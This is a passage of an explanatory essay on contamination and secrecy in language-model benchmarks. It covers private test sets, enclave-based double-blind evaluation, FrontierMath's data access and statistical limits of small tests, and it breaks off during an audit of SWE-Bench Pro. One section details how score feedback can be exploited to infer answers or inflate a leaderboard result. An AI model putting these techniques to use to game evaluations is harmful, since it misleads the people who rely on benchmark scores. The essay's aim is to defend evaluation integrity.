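Only c(m − a₁) is inflation. The term a₁ − a₂ reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets, and even a random split leaves some difference. The strongest models of 2024 had little or no gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Three benchmarks from 2026 have newer results.

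*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use outside tools such as search engines, databases and code repositories. It split 1,000 tasks at random into a public and a private half. Of 20 models, 19 did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points, and the other did 0.8 points worse. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's.

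For a model that passes 70% of the tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of almost six points in either direction. All the models were also tested on the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, nearly all of them would do better on it, as they did. A difference in difficulty cannot so easily explain why OpenAI's gaps were larger than Anthropic's. Greater exposure to the public tasks could explain that, but so could a difference in which tools each company's models handle well. Bandi and colleagues say the gaps are a reason to look more closely but not direct evidence of memorisation, which seems right.

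By contrast, the 28 models tested on AusClinBench scored higher on the 112 private questions (72.0%) than on the 30 public ones (68.3%), and only seven did better on the public questions. Epstein gives a range of 1.5 to 6.3 points for the average difference, but this accounts only for variation between models, not for the choice of questions. With 30 public questions, replacing one that every model fails with one that every model passes would raise the public score by 3.3 points, nearly the whole gap. Contamination can also be present when the public score is lower. If the public questions were ten points harder, contamination could inflate the public score by six points and still leave it four points below the private score.

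In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe a Meta benchmark with 615 public and 205 private problems. They tested 22 models, many at several settings for how long the model may think, for a total of 47 configurations. Scores on the public and private problems correlated at about 0.97, and the paper reports no systematic advantage on the public problems. But Meta kept all 820 problems private until the tests were over, so no model could have trained on the "public" ones. The result shows that the two sets match well, but not whether memory raises scores on published questions.

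GIM is more useful as a baseline for later tests. Patel and colleagues measure ability on a scale where the whole ranking spans about three units. Without any contamination, the public and private results typically differed by 0.13 units, and for about one configuration in twenty they differed by more than 0.45. A future model's gap will have to be clearly larger than that to suggest contamination.

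Even after publication, a high correlation between private and public scores would not rule out inflation of the public ones. Suppose three models score 40, 55 and 70% on the private questions and 50, 65 and 80% on the public ones. Every public score is ten points higher, yet the correlation is 1, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the models' relative positions.

GIM's scoring method could also hide such a shift. It estimates each problem's difficulty from the models' results, so if every model had memorised the public problems, the method would rate those problems as easy. Meta can avoid this by scoring later models with the difficulty estimates from before publication.

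Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models, mostly from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, ranked on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. When they ranked the models on newly written questions, the correlation with the original ranking was still 0.972.

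They also checked that their method could detect a leak. A version of Llama 2 that had trained on a test scored an average of 19 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones, after allowing for the effect of rewording on a model that had not trained on the test. On GSM8K, the most heavily trained version dropped 17 places when the questions were reworded. The method did not detect models that had trained on the reworded questions, but the newly written questions did.

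This is good evidence that contamination did not greatly change the order of those 47 models, but weaker evidence about the size of their scores. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, half the models had to be given an advantage of about 16 points on half the questions before the correlation between the rankings fell below 0.97, so the correlation can be near that level even when some models benefit a lot.

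The study also doesn't establish the first half of its title for the public models. It measures contamination relative to a Llama 2 model that it assumes is clean, and the typical public model showed no more contamination than that one. This would happen if all of them, including Llama 2, had memorised the tests to the same degree, or if hardly any of them had. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better, but anyone who wants to know whether a model answers 60% or 75% of medical questions correctly needs to know how much memorisation inflated its score.

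### Problems without published answers

Recent mathematics gives the clearest cases in which a model cannot have recalled the answer. Nobody had published solutions to Epoch AI's Erdős problems or First Proof's research problems before the training cut-off. AI systems produced good solutions to seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch.

This shows that strong models do more than recall published answers, but memory may still help them. For example, three systems solved one First Proof problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result.

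The results also provide little evidence of how far other public scores are inflated. A model that can prove a new theorem can surely do school arithmetic, so having seen GSM8K can hardly raise its score. That reasoning doesn't apply to a test of drug rules or historical facts, which can't be answered through mathematical skill. The same model could solve an open problem and still score ten points higher on a medical benchmark than it would have without leaked questions.

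### What would settle the question

An evaluator calculating the inflation c(m − a) needs to know the share of questions the model has seen, c, and the effect of seeing them, m − a. If developers disclosed their training data, outsiders could estimate c, counting reworded copies that a simple search misses, but they would still not know m − a. Olmo 3, for example, gained nothing on GSM8K although the full test had leaked.

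A developer could supply the missing part by planting questions in the training data of a frontier model. It would commission 2,000 new questions and add a random half to the data, varying the number of copies of each (one, four or sixteen) and whether they appear early or late in training. The trained model would then answer all 2,000. Because the choice was random, the two halves would be equally hard apart from chance, so the difference in accuracy would measure m − a. For a model with an accuracy of about 60%, 1,000 questions in each group would give the average effect to within about four points. Separate estimates for each number of copies and each stage would need more questions.

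Wei and colleagues show how a developer could then use planted questions, or "spikes", to correct other scores. The developer first measures how familiar each planted question looks to the model, for example from the probabilities it assigns to the words. This shows how to turn a familiarity measurement into a probability pᵢ that the model has seen question i. A second model helps to estimate qᵢ, the chance that the first would have answered correctly without exposure. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average of

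pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ

Suppose a model answers a question correctly. There is a 90% chance that it had seen the question before, and it would have had a 40% chance of solving it without having seen it. The answer then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points instead of one.

In the MMLU simulations, this correction cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 for the most heavily copied questions, and from 6.4 to 1.4 for those with 16 copies. For questions that had appeared only once, it raised the error slightly, from 1.8 points to 2.3, because the familiarity measures barely distinguished them from new ones. It also worked poorly when the leaked questions were the hard ones, leaving an error of 15.4 points. All the leaks in the simulations were exact copies, so the method's performance on paraphrases is unknown.

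This would take a developer little effort. About ten planted questions are enough to calibrate the familiarity measure, although estimating qᵢ takes several hundred. Planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as planted test questions in a simpler version of the correction, which only gives less weight to familiar questions. Wei and colleagues note that the developers of Apertus, an open model, have already inserted marked texts to study what it memorises. Only the company that trains a closed frontier model can insert such texts into its training data.

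## Whether private questions stay private

An evaluator testing a model that runs on its developer's servers has to send the private questions to that developer, which would gain most from knowing them.

The company normally receives the questions and its own model's replies, but not the reference answers. This leak is less damaging than losing the whole file, but the company could hire people to write the answers, and many of a strong model's replies will be correct anyway. If evaluators use a model from the same company to grade the replies, they usually have to send it the reference answers too.

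### What developers receive and what they promise

The best-known count of test data sent to a developer comes from a 2024 review by Balloccu and colleagues of papers that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) reports that 42% of the papers may have leaked data to OpenAI, because the researchers had used a form of access whose terms did not rule out training on conversations. The leaks came to 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but the count does not show whether it did. The review describes how researchers worked when ChatGPT was new.

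An evaluator can avoid most of the risk that a company will train on private questions by using a service, such as OpenAI's API, whose terms exclude training by default. But the company may still store the questions for a while, as Google and OpenAI did with First Proof's problems. Some evaluators negotiate a stricter arrangement called zero logging, in which the company promises to store nothing.

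Evaluators can't check any of these promises. Zhang and colleagues relied on one when they sent GSM1k to commercial models, believing that the providers do not train on such queries. Rajore and colleagues add that even a well-meaning developer may struggle to pick test questions out of the user conversations it trains on.

Google researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that zero logging and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that all three co-wrote, warns that such arrangements could still fail by accident. Neither text describes a case in which a private test got into training despite a zero-logging agreement. The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and outsiders would probably never hear of such an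 accident.

### Five ways to run a private test

TRUCE is a free software platform from Microsoft Research India for testing models on private questions. It supports five arrangements, which differ in whom the participants have to trust.

The simplest way to test a model on private questions is to send them to the developer's API and trust the developer not to train on them. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator can instead download them and run the test on its own computers. The questions then stay with the evaluator, and readers only have to trust the evaluator to run the test properly. This works well, but it can't be done with the closed models that people most want to compare.

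A third party can also receive both the weights and the questions, run the test and publish the score, but both sides then have to trust it with their secrets. Developers of frontier models are reluctant to do this because the weights are very valuable and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

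A secure enclave replaces the third party with hardware. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer encrypts the weights, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and only the enclave can decrypt them. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cryptographic computation removes that last need for trust, because neither side hands over its data in readable form. One building block is secret sharing. To share the number 7, a party picks a random number, say 412, keeps it, and sends the other party 7 − 412 = −405, which is meaningless without the 412. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, so that the second number looks completely random. The two parties can add shared numbers without communicating, since each adds up its own pieces. Multiplying two shared numbers requires an exchange of messages,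 and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, so running one this way takes a great deal of communication.

TRUCE uses EzPC for this. Rajore and colleagues measured how long it takes per question and compared that with the times on a third party's ordinary machine and in an enclave.

| Model | Questions | Third party | Enclave | EzPC | Data sent with EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
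| BERT-Base | 1,821 | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata | 5,010 | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,153 | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |

For Llama 2, the whole test takes four and a half minutes on an ordinary machine, about 1% longer in an enclave, and about 17 and a half hours with EzPC, which exchanges some 39 gigabytes for every question. Rajore and colleagues call EzPC's running time and data transfer tractable. That is fair for a model with 7 billion weights and texts of about 100 tokens, the length they used for timing, but many current models are far larger and write thousands of tokens per answer.

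EzPC also requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture, which makers of closed models usually keep secret, and its most efficient versions assume that both sides follow the protocol honestly. An enclave can hide both the architecture and the weights. Of the five arrangements, only the enclave currently looks practical for closed frontier models without giving either side's secrets to somebody else.

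Rajore and colleagues also propose a way to check the quality of private questions without publishing them, by having an auditor examine 100 chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of the whole set were sound, the chance of all 100 passing would be below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Ten random problems would be enough for a set as faulty as FrontierMath was before its June 2026 update. With 42% of the problems needing attention, all ten would be sound only 0.4% of the time. The auditor has to be able to recognise a fault, though, and in research mathematics that can take hours per problem.

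A dishonest evaluator could write good questions just to show the auditor. To prevent this, the evaluator first hands over a cryptographic commitment to every question, which hides the question but prevents anyone from changing it later. The auditor then chooses which questions the evaluator must reveal. If the test runs in an enclave, the enclave can check that the evaluator is using the same questions it committed to.

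### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. Google supplied the weights, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) handled the prompts for the first test. These prompts came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark, and belonged to a reserve that no model had ever processed. They were meant to elicit hate speech, material on self-harm, and help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime. In the second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

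In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2, a public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing secret was involved. Both trials used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined.

Before AVERI sent its prompts, it needed evidence that the machine at the other end was a real enclave running the agreed software. Trask and colleagues describe how an enclave provides this evidence, a procedure known as remote attestation:

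1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip signs the list of hashes.
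3. Each participant sends the enclave a new random number, which has to appear in the signed report. Without this, someone could present an old report from a machine that has since changed.
4. The participants compare the hashes with those they expect. Ideally, they get the expected values by building the same software themselves from its public source code.
5. If everything matches, they encrypt their data with a key that the enclave created when it started and included in the report. Only that enclave can read the data.

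The signed hashes are of little use if the approved software sends the prompts to Google. Both sides therefore have to review the programs that will run, but Google wants to hide parts of its model code, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. PySyft lets each side black out the sensitive passages. A tool then checks that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, all of which, like adding two arrays, can't send anything over a network. Each side reads the rest, and the enclave runs nothing until both have agreed.

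AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither AVERI nor the Singapore institute could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

The pilot fell short of the full scheme in several ways, most of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting Google's model software to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. The approved list did not cover all of the code either, and AVERI knew about both gaps when it went ahead. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system used in the enclave, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

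Google, whose model was being tested, also owned the cloud that hosted the enclave and had written code that nobody else could fully check. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against them. The pilot made it much less likely that the prompts would end up in Google's logs by accident, but it is weaker evidence that Google could not have read them if it had wanted to.

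Enclaves have technical weaknesses too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing, along with more active attacks and tricks with memory addresses. Once a weakness is known, users can refuse to send data to enclaves whose signed report lists the vulnerable software, but this doesn't protect data they have already sent.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot tests the procedure but provides no evidence about how safe the model is or whether contamination had affected its earlier results. It used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. An enclave also can't show that the weights loaded into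 it are the ones the developer's customers use.

### FrontierMath

An enclave doesn't help if the developer already has the questions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, became the best-known example of this because OpenAI paid for it.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which came only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding at that point, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could read both them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this either.

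The terms became widely known in January 2025, after an online post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In a reply, Epoch AI said it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on held-out problems, which were not ready yet.

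Epoch AI then described a planned held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a proper test needs problems nobody at OpenAI has seen. The objection has some force, since a company that can commission 300 problems can also pay mathematicians to solve 50. It could also train on similar problems without using the originals.

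But OpenAI would have received the problem statements anyway once Epoch AI tested a model that OpenAI hosts. After technical trouble with the API, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest problems (Tier 4) by hand on the ChatGPT website. The run included 20 problems that Epoch AI holds out from OpenAI entirely, so their statements and the model's ten correct answers passed through OpenAI's servers.

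By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions to all 28. The table compares results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with results on the rest. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

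| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, and found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. Both statements are correct, but the figures can't rule out a sizeable advantage on problems whose solutions OpenAI has. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on those problems than on the held-out ones. With only 53 held-out problems, chance could account for about 15 points in either direction, so the real difference could be anything from slightly negative to about 25 points.

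Both models did much better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, but their scores on the other problems could still be inflated. Access to solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so the held-out problems were probably easier for these models, though chance may also have contributed. That difference in difficulty could hide some inflation. A better check would be to test strong models from other companies on both groups of problems. Of these companies, only OpenAI has the solutions to the problems that weren't held out, so if its models did relatively better on those problems than other companies' models, the gap would be hard to explain by difficulty.

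GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work on a Tier 4 problem no earlier model had solved. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

All these results predate the June 2026 update, in which Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. FrontierMath now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. This access is now disclosed, but readers who compare an OpenAI model with a rival on FrontierMath should still look for separate scores on the held-out problems.

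### What the scores give away

A developer can fit a model to a private test without seeing the questions if it can submit many versions and learn their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described a company that tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. Repeated submissions can also fit a model to a fixed set of private questions.

Suppose a developer submits k versions that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of a, to a test of n questions. Each score varies by chance around a, with a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). The highest of k independent scores lies on average no more than √(2 ln k) standard deviations above a. Multiplying the two gives a limit on the average inflation of the winning score:

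inflation ≤ √(ln k / 2n)

With 100 versions and 200 questions, the limit is √(4.61/400), or 10.7 points. The formula slightly overstates the effect. If the true accuracy is 50% (a = 0.5), the standard deviation is 3.5 points and the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the winner would score about 59%.

The effect is smaller in practice because real versions of a model resemble one another. If all 100 versions give the same answers to 160 of the questions and answer the other 40 by coin toss, the best one gains about four points by luck. That could still change the order of a crowded leaderboard.

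A developer that submits lists of answers instead of a model can use the scores to infer the correct answers, as well as pick the luckiest list. On a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, it could find every correct answer with 201 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls. It could also cheat with fewer submissions. If it submitted 100 random lists, reversed every list that scored below 50%, and took the majority answer to each question, the resulting list would score about 71% on average, without anyone reading the questions. Most evaluators with private tests run the models themselves, which prevents this probing, but developers can still pick a lucky version of a model.

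Limiting the number of submissions helps only modestly, because the inflation grows slowly with the number of versions. Cutting 100 independent versions to ten reduces the inflation from nine points to about five. Using four times as many questions halves the inflation for any number of versions.

Another remedy is to announce a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard of this kind, the Ladder, in 2015. If the margin is five points and a developer's score goes from 60% to 62%, the leaderboard still shows 60%, and the developer learns only that the new version did not gain five points. The margin has to allow for the number of attempts, because if a developer tested 100 independent versions on 200 questions, at least one would often beat a five-point margin by luck. A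 wide margin also hides real but modest progress.

The cleanest solution is to choose the best version on one set of questions and report its score on another. A version that got lucky on the first 200 questions is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the next 200. The evaluator has to withhold scores on the second set until the developer has chosen, or the developer will start using them to choose. PySyft can release a result to one side only, so an enclave test could keep these scores from the developer until then.

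### Noticing a leak

Evaluators who can't prevent every leak can prepare to detect one with a canary string. In a public benchmark, such a string mainly helps developers filter the file out of their training data. In a private benchmark, the evaluator puts 32 random characters, each drawn from a set of 16 digits and letters, into the file and never publishes them. Later, the evaluator gives a new model the first 16 characters and asks for the rest. A model that wasn't trained on the string has a chance of about one in 18 billion billion (16¹⁶) of getting it right, so a correct continuation is practically proof of a leak.

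The evaluator can also find out which copy of the file leaked by putting a different string in each one. But evaluators normally send the questions one by one, without the string at the top of the file. To detect a leak from a developer's logs, they would have to put the string in the prompts themselves, which would let the developer, and perhaps the model, recognise them as test questions.

If the model can't complete the string, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the questions. Models rarely memorise a random string after seeing it once or twice, and a developer may have removed the string from the training data but kept the questions.

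A reserve of unused questions, like the one for GSM1k, can reveal leaks even when no verbatim text from the leaked questions remains. But sending the reserve to a hosted model exposes it just as the other questions were exposed, so the evaluator can make a clean comparison only once. Testing in an enclave could make the reserve last longer, since the developer would not receive the questions.

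## How much a small private test can show

A private test can stay secret and still mislead, because it is usually small. Scale AI spent roughly $150 on each GSM1k problem. At that rate, 50 questions cost $7,500 and 1,000 cost $150,000. Expert work costs far more. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Many test writers therefore stop at a few dozen questions. With so few, the chance selection of questions can change a score by more than memorisation does.

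### Sampling error

Suppose a model gets 35 of 50 questions right, a score of 70%. The author really wants to know p, the model's accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the test. If the author picks n questions independently, the score varies from one selection to the next with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true accuracy on questions of that kind and n is the number of questions. The test's author doesn't know p and uses the score in its place. For a score of 70% on 50 questions, this gives √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or 6.5 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, so the 95% interval extends about 13 points either way, from 57% to 83%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting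 the standard error beside every score.

This formula makes the interval too narrow on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate. It runs from 84% to 100% for a score of 20 out of 20, and from 56% to 81% for 35 out of 50.

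A test with related questions is less informative than one with the same number of unrelated questions. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error tripled. An author who writes ten problems and turns each into five variants has 50 questions, but if a model always solves all five variants or none, the test is only as informative as one with ten unrelated questions. The standard error of a 70% score is then 14.5 points.

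### Comparing two scores

The public and private scores both have sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on the public questions and 72% on the private ones, and each set has 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is 8.5 points, more than the difference itself. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here that requires an observed gap of at least about 17 points, which would occur in only 16% of such comparisons. An author who got a significant result would also overestimate the gap, since 17 points is about twice the true figure.

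Miller gives a formula for planning the size of a test. For two separate sets of n questions each, with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a fall from 80% to 72%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2016) / 0.0064 ≈ 440

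Detecting a fall from 80% on the public set to 72% on the private set takes about 440 questions in each. At GSM1k's price per question, the private set would cost about $66,000. Detecting a fall from 80% to 76% would take about 1,700 questions in each set. If the public set has 1,300 questions, 290 private ones are enough to detect the eight-point fall, but no public set, however large, brings that number below about 250.

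Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. If the author happens to pick hard questions, both scores drop, and much of that drop cancels out in the comparison. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose two models score 80% and 72%, with the first alone right on 12% of the questions and the second alone right on 4%. About 190 questions then give the same statistical power.

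Even so, small tests often can't rank similar systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has a set of 322 items on which its five best fine-tuned systems disagree about 3.6% of the time. At a stricter 1% significance level, the set can detect differences of 3.6 points or more between them, but the largest gap is 2.8. A single language has about 26 items. If two systems disagree on a quarter of those, one has to lead by 34 points before the result means much. Larger benchmarks have the same problem. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the 36 pairs in the ranking.

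Models also tend to answer the same question differently on different attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If both models solve about half the problems, the difference must reach 11 percentage points when the evaluator treats the scores as coming from separate tests. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 for typical pairs.

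Repeating questions takes much less work than writing new ones, but it can't replace new questions entirely. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. With 50 such questions and one attempt at each, the standard error is 7.1 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 4.1, because the test's author could still have picked unusually easy or hard questions. This remaining error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how a model does on those exact 50 tasks.

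A small test is limited in how well it can compare models, even when its questions are too hard to guess. Wang accepts that one solution to an important open problem is impressive by itself. But a set of such problems can't distinguish between models until at least one model solves one. Once several models have solved a few, the small number of problems again makes their scores hard to compare.

### Memory or difficulty

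A large enough test can show that a gap is real, but not what caused it. The best-studied example comes from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark in which a program has to name the object in a photograph. By 2019, researchers had been comparing designs on the same test images for almost a decade, and they might have kept designs that suited those images. A developer can do the same with a private test by submitting many versions to it.

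In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on 10,000 new photographs. They took the photographs from the website Flickr, the source of the original ImageNet test images, chose pictures from a similar period and closely followed the original labelling procedure. The models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original ones. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point of that drop.

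Two other results were evidence that overfitting to the old images had not caused the lower scores. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If newer models had improved by overfitting, they should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, though they could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new test by about the same amount.

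The team's own data showed how easily this could happen. At least ten paid workers judged whether each candidate image belonged to its category. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who said yes, and models tend to do better on images with a high selection frequency. The team built three test sets from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled images from each.

| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in models' average accuracy |
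|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers said yes | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled images changed the average score by almost 14 points. The first row is still puzzling. The original images had a selection frequency of 71% in the same trial, so the matched set should have been no harder.

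Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself explained most of the drop in accuracy. Ten workers give only a rough measure of an image's selection frequency. ImageNet's creators had weeded out unclear pictures, whereas the new candidates came almost straight from Flickr and were probably worse on average. A new image with a high score was therefore more likely than an original one with the same score to be a mediocre image that had been lucky with its ten workers. They compare this to flipping coins. If someone flips 1,024 fair coins ten times each, about one will land heads every time. That coin looks like one with two heads, but in the next ten flips it will land heads about five times.

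The team showed each image to 40 new workers. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, while the new images meant to match them had 80.7%. The team estimated that this mismatch caused 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy. The remaining 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from overfitting or from other differences between the images.

Someone writing a private twin can make the same mistake by trying each draft question on a handful of people and keeping the questions with the right success rate. If the drafts are harder on average than the public questions, the ones kept will include hard questions that a few people happened to solve. The finished set will be harder than the trial suggested, and models will do worse on it than on the public questions even if they have memorised nothing.

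### Keeping only what today's model fails

If a programmer keeps only tasks that a leading model has failed, as Yang does, the test understates that model's ability and makes almost any other model look like an improvement.

A hypothetical programmer gives today's model 100 tasks. The model always solves 40 of them, solves each of another 40 half the time and never solves the last 20, so its true accuracy is 60%. On the first attempt it fails about 20 of the uncertain tasks and all 20 of the hard ones, and the programmer keeps these 40. Next year's model also solves 60 tasks on average, but it solves ten that today's model never solved and fails ten that today's model always solved.

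| Today's model's chance of success | Tasks tried | Tasks kept | Solved by today's model on a new attempt | Solved by next year's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 20 (50%) |

Today's model starts at 0% because the programmer kept only the tasks it failed. Next year's model scores 50%, even though it is no better overall. If the programmer runs today's model again, it scores 25%, which halves the apparent gain. Yang has noticed that running a prompt again can be enough to make a failed task pass. The other half of the gain remains because the test leaves out the ten tasks that only today's model can do.

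*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) found the first of these effects in real data from SkillsBench, which compares AI agents' results with and without added instructions called skills. In cases picked because the skill seemed to do harm, the agents' success rate was 56.2 percentage points lower with the skill, but it was only 9.9 points lower in trials of the same cases that weren't used to pick them. Some of the harm was probably real, but most of the original figure came from choosing cases by their results.

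The second effect also appears in experiments. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four language tests and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models changed with the filter, and models that shared a base with the filter lost the most. A filter based on one model may also not work for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% from the answer options alone.

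### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Keeping only the failed tasks also raises the share of faulty ones. If five of the programmer's 100 tasks reject every correct solution, all five will be among the 40 that the programmer keeps, and their share of the test will rise from 5% to 12.5%. Phang and colleagues similarly found that their filtered tests contained an unusually large share of items on which human annotators disagreed.

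Many of the tasks that a model fails can be faulty. OpenAI checked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. These faults remained even though three experts had independently reviewed every task when OpenAI put the benchmark together.

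The company withdrew its February 2026 recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro some time after mid-June, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and studied why models had failed. After several independent rounds, a researcher made the final decision. This route found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
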